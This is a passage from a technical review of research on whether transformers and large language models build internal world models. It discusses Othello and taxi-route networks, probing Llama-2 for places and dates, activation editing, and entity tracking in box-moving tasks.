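Predicting several tokens at once helped with detours just as much, but did not improve compression. The gain in compression from predicting the next vector is also uncertain. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on two of these networks, they measured compression scores of 0.556 with next-vector prediction and 0.523 without it. On difficult trips, the network with next-vector prediction lost its place at 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the other network.

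*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better robustness for a network trained on shortest routes, but it tested this by replacing only 1% of turns. So far, the choice of training routes has mattered more than the training method. With ordinary next-token training, every network trained on random walks did far better than the ones trained on shortest routes.

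### Othello and logic puzzles

The type of data made a similar difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested both networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

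The result for random games is the best evidence so far that a transformer can treat different routes to the same state alike. It applies mostly to early positions, because Vafa and colleagues needed boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached, and random games rarely reach the same board after the first few moves.

The championship network's score of zero may be partly unfair. The order of moves can carry information about who is playing, and Karvonen's chess networks kept an estimate of the players' skill. Making different predictions after two routes to the same board might therefore help a network predict human moves. This cannot explain, however, why the championship network's games became invalid after a few unexpected but legal moves.

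All of these networks are small by current standards and learned from one kind of data, so large language models might do better. Vafa and colleagues tested some with logic puzzles about three people and three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if it leaves at least one arrangement possible. They gave the models two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether further statements were valid.

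The eight models in this experiment all date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Across all eight models, compression scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 to 0.53 for the largest Qwen 1.5 model, even though the test tried at most five continuations per pair.

These scores come from older models, and no one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. *From Word to World* (2025) tested how well language models predict the next state of text environments. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time without examples and 73% with three. Open models trained on such transitions reached 98%. Newer models can therefore predict many transitions, but these tests do not show whether they would make the same predictions after two different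 histories that lead to the same state.

### What a network learns from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, approach the question through learning. Suppose someone labels a few Othello games, and the label depends only on the final board. A network that organises games by their boards should give the same label to any other game that ends on one of those boards. The tendency to generalise in one way and not another is called inductive bias, and Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive-bias probe. For Othello it has four steps:

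1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network on 100 labelled move sequences.
3. Have the copy predict labels for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after sequence $x$, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction after training on dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

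$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is high if the network gives matching labels to two routes to the same board, and D-IB is high if it gives different labels to different boards. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The full sequences were all reorderings of the same ten moves, so a network could not succeed just by checking which squares players had used.

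Training a transformer to predict millions of Othello games did not make it more likely to generalise according to the state of the board. It scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, while a transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The network seemed to generalise partly by legal moves instead. The D-IB score was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, so the network was more likely to merge boards with the same legal moves. Similarly, when Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the whole board, the wrong boards they predicted often still had the right legal moves. This would fit the local decision rules that other researchers have found in Othello-GPT.

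The random labels make the test harder to interpret. A network that stores each of the 64 squares separately will probably give similar labels to boards that differ on only one or two squares. This would lower D-IB even if the network had every square right. Boards with the same legal moves may also have more squares in common than other boards do.

The earlier training helped a great deal when Vafa and colleagues gave transformers a more natural task, predicting which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from random weights. The first network evidently had information about the board, even if the test with 100 random labels did not reveal it.

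The taxi network also shows that a network can group states by their legal moves and still record each state accurately. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions in its activations, although each intersection could still be read separately. This grouping protects the network from some errors. If it confuses two intersections that allow the same turns, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover its true location from its record of earlier ones. But the grouping also makes errors harder for an overseer to detect, because the network can have the wrong location without making an illegal turn.

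### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The inductive-bias probe can also test worlds that are not finite automata. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then tested whether the network generalised according to the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics.

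They made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of these quantities, and trained a copy of the network on each. Since the answers were now numbers instead of labels, they measured how similar the predictions for two inputs were:

$$\hat I(x, x') = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x) - \hat m_D(x'))^2\big].$$

A value near zero means the copies made nearly the same prediction for both inputs. Vafa and colleagues compared the results with those of a simple model that received the true quantities directly. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different physical states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

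They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law behind its predictions. The correct law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the force does not depend on distance. Four other samples gave four different formulas, all incorrect. The data were sufficient to find Newton's law, because the search recovered it every time when the predictions came from a simple method that compared cases by their true masses, positions and velocities.

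In a small experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made mostly poor predictions. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the others. This is weak evidence about what the models know of physics, because the prompt didn't identify the force values as forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the transformer's failure largely on its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The vectors for these tokens started out random, so neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than distant ones. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues found that a linear readout of these vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four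 clouds of points. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on $1/r^2$.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this worked less well than using tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up as the network predicts from its own predictions. When they added noise to the training inputs to make the network more tolerant of such errors, ordinary numbers worked better than tokens.

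What the network learned also depended on how far back it could look. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. With a very short history, Liu and colleagues found representations of Newtonian forces inside it. A short history is enough because, over a small time step $\Delta t$, the next position follows approximately from the last two positions and the acceleration $a$ due to gravity:

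$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

Both kinds of network can predict orbits, but only the second represents the force that causes them. The experiment was simpler than the original, with one planet at a time and a sun whose gravity never varied, so the network did not have to infer any masses. Liu and colleagues also already knew that Newtonian motion depends only on the most recent positions. In a domain whose laws nobody knows, it would be harder to tell how much history to give a network, or which of its internal models was right.

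## Can places and dates be read from a general language model?

These experiments used small worlds (board games, street maps and orbits), and most of the networks learned about nothing else. A general language model learns from text on almost every subject, and nobody could write a simulator for all of it. If researchers could read a map and a timeline from such a model, engineers might not have to enter places and dates by hand.

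In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract places and dates from Llama-2, a family of open language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### From a name to a point on a map

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names with known coordinates or dates. Three sets contained places, one for the whole world, one for the United States and one for New York City. The other three contained historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name through the model and saved the residual-stream vector of its last token after every layer.

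They then trained linear probes by ridge regression. If each row of $A$ is the vector for one name and each row of $Y$ is the correct answer, the probe's weights $W$ minimise

$$\lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the answers that the probe predicts, for names it had not trained on.

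| Names | Number | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

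Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, and sometimes did worse. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the coordinates before giving it the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. A probe that works on bare names may therefore do worse on names in ordinary documents.

### What the spelling gives away

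Some of these names contain all or part of the answer. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County", which still includes the state. To measure how much such hints help, Garg trained predictors on counts of every run of two to four characters in the names, without using a language model. These predictors' scores are the baseline for the Llama-2 probes.

| Names | Spelling floor | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
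|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

Spelling alone accounts for more than half of the raw score for world and US places, but the probes still recover 63% to 77% of the gap between the spelling-only score and a perfect score. For New York places, the probes show no clear gain over spelling. The smaller model's score is below the spelling-only score, and the larger model's 0.36 is within the spelling-only score's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's improvement as a sign that big enough models could form detailed maps of cities, but it could equally mean that larger models make better use of borough names and numbers in the text.

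The shares are approximate. Garg could not estimate the best possible score and set it to 1, so the shares are too low if the best possible score is actually below 1. A better predictor of location from spelling would raise the floor and reduce the shares.

### A map or a list of countries?

A model can know more than the spelling of a name and still have no map. Suppose its activations record only which country a place is in, with $z_c = 1$ for the right country and $z_c = 0$ for all others. A linear probe could then compute

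$$\text{latitude} = \sum_c \ell_c\, z_c,$$

where $\ell_c$ is the average latitude of country $c$. The probe would have learned the layout of the countries from its labels, and the model would have supplied only a list.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They defined the error for each place as the share of all predicted locations that were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out, so the probe still did much better than guessing. It usually put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not at the right distance. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark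 call the tests weak evidence for a map, because a hierarchy of regions larger than countries could produce the same results.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used a harder version of the test, leaving out whole continents. Probes on Llama-2-7B then did worse than always guessing the average of the missing coordinates. The two results are compatible, since a probe can use a missing country's neighbours to place it, but a missing continent has few neighbours in the training data.

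Country membership also explains most of the original score. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than the probe on Llama-2-7B, which scored 0.88 for both. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz removed the information about countries from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained, these correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The model therefore does contain some information about where places are within their countries, but a probe trained to fit the whole world mostly misses it.

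The timeline is even coarser. Nearly all the variation in year of death is between centuries, and the correlation within a century was just 0.12.

Barenholtz also asked how much of this information is available from static word vectors, without a language model. Each word's vector is a fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gives a crude location. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate places or people that share a name, give a better one.

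| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors have an unfair advantage because Barenholtz matched each name to the right article in advance, while Llama-2 had to identify what each name referred to. Llama-2 still estimates locations far more precisely, but the two are nearly equal on dates. Errors can be large even when $R^2$ is high. Half of Llama-2's location estimates were off by more than 758 km, over twice the distance from London to Paris.

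Newer models show a similar pattern in their answers. *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether 14 models could match coordinates to places. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 96.5% of the time for countries, 72.9% for provinces and 23.0% for cities, the best city score of any model tested. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. These scores measure the models' answers, not what a probe could read from the models, and models released since may do better.

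### Why text contains a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how a map can form from text alone. They start from the observation that places close to each other, or dates close in time, tend to appear together in writing. In the simplest version of their theory, the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other is

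$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)),$$

where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of the two words, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their positions in space or time, and $C$ depends only on the distance between them.

Karkada and colleagues proved that word vectors learned from such statistics vary in waves along the map or timeline. For the months, the strongest pair of waves is a sine and a cosine with a period of one year, so the twelve months lie on a circle. Historical years form an open curve because they do not repeat in a cycle. Slow waves are the strongest, and a linear probe can add them to approximate a coordinate. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model.

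The circle of months remained even after all the statistics on how often months appear together were removed, because other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words is enough to recover the order of the months.

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their result as evidence against the view that language models learn only "superficial statistics". Karkada and colleagues weaken that contrast, since the statistics of text already contain a rough map. The map's origin need not matter to an overseer as long as the map is accurate. But their theory also suggests that the model may place two distant cities too close to each other if writers often mention them together, for instance because of trade or finance.

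### Do the model's answers depend on the map?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in Llama-2-7B tracked the release dates of songs, films and books with a correlation of 0.77. They gave the model prompts stating that a work "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. Holding the neuron's activation at different values changed the predicted decade for the one song, one film and one book they tried.

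Gurnee and Tegmark also switched off single neurons while the model read Wikipedia articles. Switching off one space neuron hurt predictions most where the next word was a climate type or the text was about rainfall and temperature. Switching off another made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These are plausible uses of geographic knowledge, but they list only the ten worst cases for each neuron. For the two time neurons, most of those cases were titles of songs and albums, not dates.

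In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested editing more systematically. They looked for directions along which the activations varied with the number the model gave as its answer. They then added a multiple $\alpha$ of one direction to the vectors for a name, much as Nanda and colleagues had edited a model's representation of Othello boards.

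Llama-2-13B correctly gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. When researchers edited the model's activations along one birth-year direction, increasing the strength of the edit moved the answer to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Edits in the opposite direction moved it to 1882 and 1880. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the year in the answer was 0.84, where 1 would mean that a stronger edit never gave an earlier year. For longitude, the correlation was 0.55.

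So the directions affect the answers, but they are poor controls. The user has no way to know which $\alpha$ produces 1930, and the answers change erratically. Along the direction that best predicted birth years, the model's answer for Popper's birth year moved back to 1882, then to 1619, and then forward to 1888 as the edit grew stronger. The most extreme edit for Zittau, a town in Germany, changed the model's answer for its population from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

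Edits to one property also changed others. In Llama-2-13B, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the property Heinzerling and Inui meant to edit and 0.58 for the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Some side effects are reasonable, because someone born fifty years later should usually die later too. But people decide which quantities depend on each other in a designed simulator. In these language models, the dependence may come partly from a general direction for "larger number" that several properties share.

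A simulator must use its facts in further calculations as well as recall them, so comparing two birth years is a better test of use than stating one. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B on which of two people was born or died first, and which of two places was farther north, using only people and places for which the model had already given the right year or latitude. With the best of ten prompts for each question, the model was right 75.6% of the time on births, 74.8% on deaths and 56.0% on latitude.

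The model could state both latitudes, and a regression on its activations predicted them with an $R^2$ above 0.8, but the model did little better than chance at comparing them. When El-Shangiti and colleagues shifted the activations for the second name along the direction for birth or death year, many more answers flipped than when they used a random direction. For latitude, the difference was small. The birth-year result also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

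The evidence for dates is therefore better than for places, although the study counted every changed answer, even if it was wrong for the new date. A model could probably compare both latitudes more reliably if it wrote them out first, but it would then be working from its own text, where an overseer could read the numbers without a probe. None of these experiments changed a place's location inside the model and then tested the model's answers about its distance from another place, so they don't show whether the decoded map affects those answers.

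### Objects in a described scene

Besides the fixed locations of cities, a model may have to represent the layout of a room that it has only just read about. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B descriptions such as "The cup is above the table," using 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind.

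Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This is weak evidence for a spatial model, because the relation is written in the prompt and a search for the word would probably do as well. The directions that represent the relations are more informative. Tehenan and colleagues expected opposite relations to point in opposite directions, and the direction for "above and right" to be close to the sum of "above" and "right". After they projected the vectors onto three dimensions, the sums for diagonals in a plane, such as this one, were within about 6 degrees of the real directions on average. In the full activation space, the average angle was 67 degrees. The model's vectors therefore contain a regular spatial pattern, but much of each vector lies outside it.

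To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was. They counted the result as a success if the answer named the direction they had added.

| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

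The overall rate was 74.3%. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but this does not explain why "behind" failed. Even the perfect scores are ambiguous, because adding a direction might make the word "above" more likely without moving the cup in any internal scene. A stricter test would add the "above" direction and then ask where the table is. If the cup had moved in an internal scene, the model should answer "below the cup".

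*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion from a wider range of spatial tasks. Linear probes predicted the relevant quantities with an $R^2$ of at most 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing activations in the middle layers shifted the models' answers towards a different layout, but the study found that the spatial information faded quickly, differed from task to task and only weakly influenced the models' decisions.

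### From a map to a simulator

Even a perfect map would not be a simulator, because it would not predict how the world changes. In Othello, a probe reads a different board after every move. Cairo's latitude stays the same whatever anyone does, so it is more like the fact that C4 is next to D4 than like the position of the discs. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their maps and timelines as ingredients of a world model, not as a model of cause and effect. Tehenan and colleagues say that they did not study movement, which would require a transition rule.

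Suppose an AI system has to plan deliveries, and an overseer wants to know what happens if a lorry leaves Lyon for Turin and a tunnel on the route closes. The decoded coordinates of the two cities give the distance between them in a straight line, once the overseer supplies the formula

$$d = R \arccos\big(\sin\varphi_1\sin\varphi_2 + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\cos(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\big),$$

where $R$ is the radius of the Earth, $\varphi$ is latitude and $\lambda$ is longitude. They do not show which roads exist, how the closure changes the route or when the lorry will arrive. The taxi networks trained on Manhattan at least linked each turn to the next intersection, and researchers could decode part of that link. The probes for places and dates recover nothing comparable. A language model may well know a good deal about tunnels and lorries, but reading the coordinates of Lyon does not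 reveal it.

An engineer designing a simulator could also get more accurate coordinates from a database than from a probe. Gurnee and Tegmark took the true locations of their world places from DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia, which the engineer could load directly. Decoding would be more valuable for facts that no database contains, but researchers would then have no correct answers for training the probe or finding its mistakes.

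## Does a language model keep an up-to-date picture of a changing situation?

A language model can learn a fixed fact, such as Cairo's latitude, during training. But the contents of a cupboard or the settings of a computer change, so a model that has to act on them must work out their present state from the text in its prompt. A designed simulator tracks changes with a running state, a record of the whole situation that it updates after every event. A language model might do the same, or it might work on demand, inferring only the part of the state it needs when a question arrives. An overseer could read a running state at any time, but if the model works on demand, there may be no complete state to read.

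### Beakers of coloured liquid

Early evidence seemed to suggest that language models update their picture of a situation as it changes. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied the language models BART and T5. One of their datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. After training the models further on such texts, they fitted linear probes to read each beaker's final contents from the vectors for the words that first described it. Those words come before the instructions, but in the part of the models they probed, a word's vector also depends on the words that follow it.

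The probe on T5 was right for 75.5% of beakers, and it got all seven right in 14.3% of cases. In a second dataset, taken from a text adventure game, it was right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, and it got the whole situation right in 53.8% of cases.

Li, Nye and Andreas also edited T5's activations. They used two texts, one in which the first of two beakers is drained and one in which the second is drained. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the part for the second beaker's description with the corresponding part from the second text. If the model used these activations, it should then treat both beakers as empty. Its next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

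A reanalysis in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) makes the probe results look much weaker. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers in the test still had their original contents. Another 24.9% ended up empty, which can often be inferred from a single instruction to drain them. The probe was right on 86.8% of these easy cases, but on only 3.1% of the remaining 12.4%, where several steps had to be combined. A rule that reported the original contents, or "empty" after a drain, could have scored up to 87.6%, more than the probe did. The editing experiment is similarly limited because it only emptied beakers.

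### Seven boxes and one question

Kim and Schuster designed a task with fewer shortcuts. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence about what one box contains. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this task to examine the internals of newer models.

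In the worked example, Box 0 starts with an apple, Box 1 with a peach, and Box 2 with a clock and a jar. The other four boxes hold one object each. Someone then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The prompt ends partway through a sentence about Box 1, and the model should complete it with the peach, the watch and the apple.

Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the vector of the last word in the prompt. They trained one set to predict which box each object was in, and the other to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the question.

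| Object | Correct answer, whole situation | Correct answer, queried box |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Box 1 | yes |
| Peach | Box 1 | yes |
| Watch | Box 1 | yes |
| Clock | Box 2 | no |
| Jar | in no box | no |

For CodeLlama-13B, the whole-situation probes were right on less than 30% of the objects that the text mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. The queried-box probes were right on about 90%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. A third set of probes accurately detected whether the text had mentioned an object, so the last vector contains some information about the other objects but very little about where they are.

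The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because most objects are not in the queried box. In the example, a probe that always output "no" would be right about six of the nine objects mentioned. Two more informative measures are the share of objects in the box that the probe identified and the share of its positive answers that were correct. Tang and colleagues report both for CodeLlama-13B at three places in the text. In the first row, the probe had to identify the contents of the box that the operation had just changed.

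| Where the probe read | Accuracy | Objects found | Positive answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last word of the prompt | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and last rows have almost the same accuracy, but only the last gives a usable reading, and that reading is rough. The model seems to gather the contents of a box only after the question names that box.

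The model seems to combine the operations in parallel at that point, rather than working through them in order, one layer after another. Tang and colleagues trained probes for the earlier contents of the queried box. If the model had applied the operations one by one, these probes should have done best in earlier layers, but all the probes did best at about the same layers.

### How the models remove an object

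When a text says that someone puts an object in a numbered box, the model can answer a question about the box's contents by looking up the earlier sentence. Tang and colleagues traced this lookup through four groups of attention heads in CodeLlama-13B. The first group links the box number in the earlier sentence to the object's position in the text. When the question repeats the box number, the second group finds the earlier mention, and the third passes the object's position to the last word. The fourth uses that position to find the object and raise its score as the answer.

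Removal is harder to handle in this way, because the sentence that placed the object in the box is still in the text. The models use a signal in the activations that makes an object less likely to appear in the answer, which Tang and colleagues call a remove tag. Probes could detect that an object had left a particular box from two words in the removal sentence, the object and the box number. The researchers then erased this information from one word at a time. The model listed the object again when the information was erased at the object in an early layer, but not when it was erased at the box number. So the tag that affects the answer is attached to the object alone, and it suppresses the object in every box.

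This shortcut does no harm in the original task, where each object exists only once. But it should cause errors when an object belongs in one box after being removed from another. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such cases and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out. They then cancelled the tag in the prompts where the model had made this error.

| Case | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
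|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and later puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The pills are the clearest test. The hat is less clear because the instruction about it is impossible to carry out, and a human reader might also conclude that the hat is gone. The peach shows a real difference between the models. The larger model almost always took account of the later sentence, so its 50% repair rate rests on only a few prompts. Cancelling the tag seldom helped the smaller model with the peach, probably because the model also has to put the two operations in the right order.

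These repair rates come from the best single layer, and only from prompts the researchers already knew had failed. To cancel the right tags in a new text, an overseer would need a separate record of which object is in which box.

### Why Othello-GPT holds the whole board

Othello-GPT recomputes the entire board at each move instead of updating it step by step. The language models don't update step by step either, but they work out the contents of just one box, when asked about it.

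Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of their task lets a model answer without tracking the state as it changes. Every object that can appear in the answer also appears in the text, and every operation names the object it affects, so a model can find the relevant sentences and copy from them. This would not work in Othello, because the move list leaves out which discs each move flips.

Some research suggests that training does not encourage a model to learn information that isn't directly relevant to its task. Othello-GPT has to predict a legal move after every token, and the legal moves depend on the whole board. But in ordinary text, a question about Box 5 may never come, so a model gains little by tracking Box 5.

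If this is right, different training should produce a running state, and some evidence suggests that it can. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a language model trained to carry a "thinking state" forward through tasks such as tracking a switch through a series of flips. After training on short sequences, it did better on longer ones, of up to 100 updates, than a model that wrote out its reasoning.

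### What the probes could have missed

Each of these probes reads the vector of a single token. Tang and colleagues tried the last word, the other words of the question, the full stop after the last operation and the box numbers, but a model could spread its record over many tokens. The lookup mechanism requires something like this, because the question comes after the sentences describing the boxes, so the vectors for those sentences must together contain enough to answer about any box.

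An overseer could try to combine readings from all these tokens, as a method called propositional probing does for facts stated in a text. But the original sentences also contain everything needed to determine what is in each box. If a program read "watch put into Box 1" and "apple moved to Box 1" from the activations and then worked out the contents of Box 1 using rules about boxes that a person had written, it would be a designed simulator that takes its input from a network.

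Probe results may also depend on how the labels describe the situation, as they did in Othello. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) probed a network trained on Sudoku at a single token, the one marking the end of the clues. Probes for the digit in each of the 81 cells did much better than chance but were not perfect, and the study then tried other descriptions of the grid, such as which digits could still go in a cell. Tang and colleagues also tried a second description of the boxes, with a separate probe for each of the 700 pairs of object and box. At the box numbers in CodeLlama-13B, these probes performed close to chance when they had to cover earlier sentences as well as the current one. This makes a hidden running state less likely, though a third description might still reveal one.

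### Stronger models and longer texts

The choice of models is a more serious limit, because a model that does the task badly may lack a picture of the situation that a better model has. When prompted without worked examples, as in the probing experiments, CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of a non-empty box at most 28.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B at most 56.3%. When Tang and colleagues added two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B was right 91.3% of the time after one change to the queried box and 57.3% after seven.

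Language models do much better on short stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses stories in which a character tidies a room and moves objects between a basket, a box, a bag and a drawer. People gave the right final location 75% to 79% of the time. A model with 410 million parameters matched people when the test compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect.

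These scores don't show how the models track the objects, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge. In their example stories, the answer is always the place where the character last put the object, so a model could find it with a single lookup when it reads the question.

Long sequences of changes are a better test of whether a model keeps a running state. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow balls under cups through a series of swaps, count coins in piles, and keep track of buy and sell orders in a market. A model with a running state needs only a fixed amount of memory to follow the cups, however many swaps there are. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, frontier models including GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often did no better than simple baselines on these three tasks, although they were close to perfect at finding facts stated in texts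 of the same length.

These results are hard to reconcile with a reliable running state inside the models. But Yen and colleagues limited how much the models could write before answering, and some reached the limit without getting far. The researchers also told the models not to use code. A model that could use code could track the cups with a few lines of Python, but that program would be a designed simulator written by the model.

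### Writing the state down

A model can also keep the state in its written reasoning. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) compares a model that writes out its steps to a recurrent network, which carries a state forward from one step to the next, except that the model's state is in the text.

The benefit of writing out intermediate steps is easy to see in older models. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people in a line who swap places, then asked models whether one person was to the left or right of another. Without written steps, Llama 3 70B was right 82% of the time after one swap, but mostly close to guessing after two or more. With written steps, it was right 72% to 90% of the time through ten swaps. GPT-4o was right at least 96% of the time with or without them, so a stronger model may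 need written steps only for longer sequences.

Writing text could help the model because the text stores the state, or because writing gives the model a chance to work the state out again. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separated these two explanations using an agent that had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, a message named a file whose lock had just switched but didn't give the new setting, so the agent had to work it out from the history, which always stayed in its prompt.

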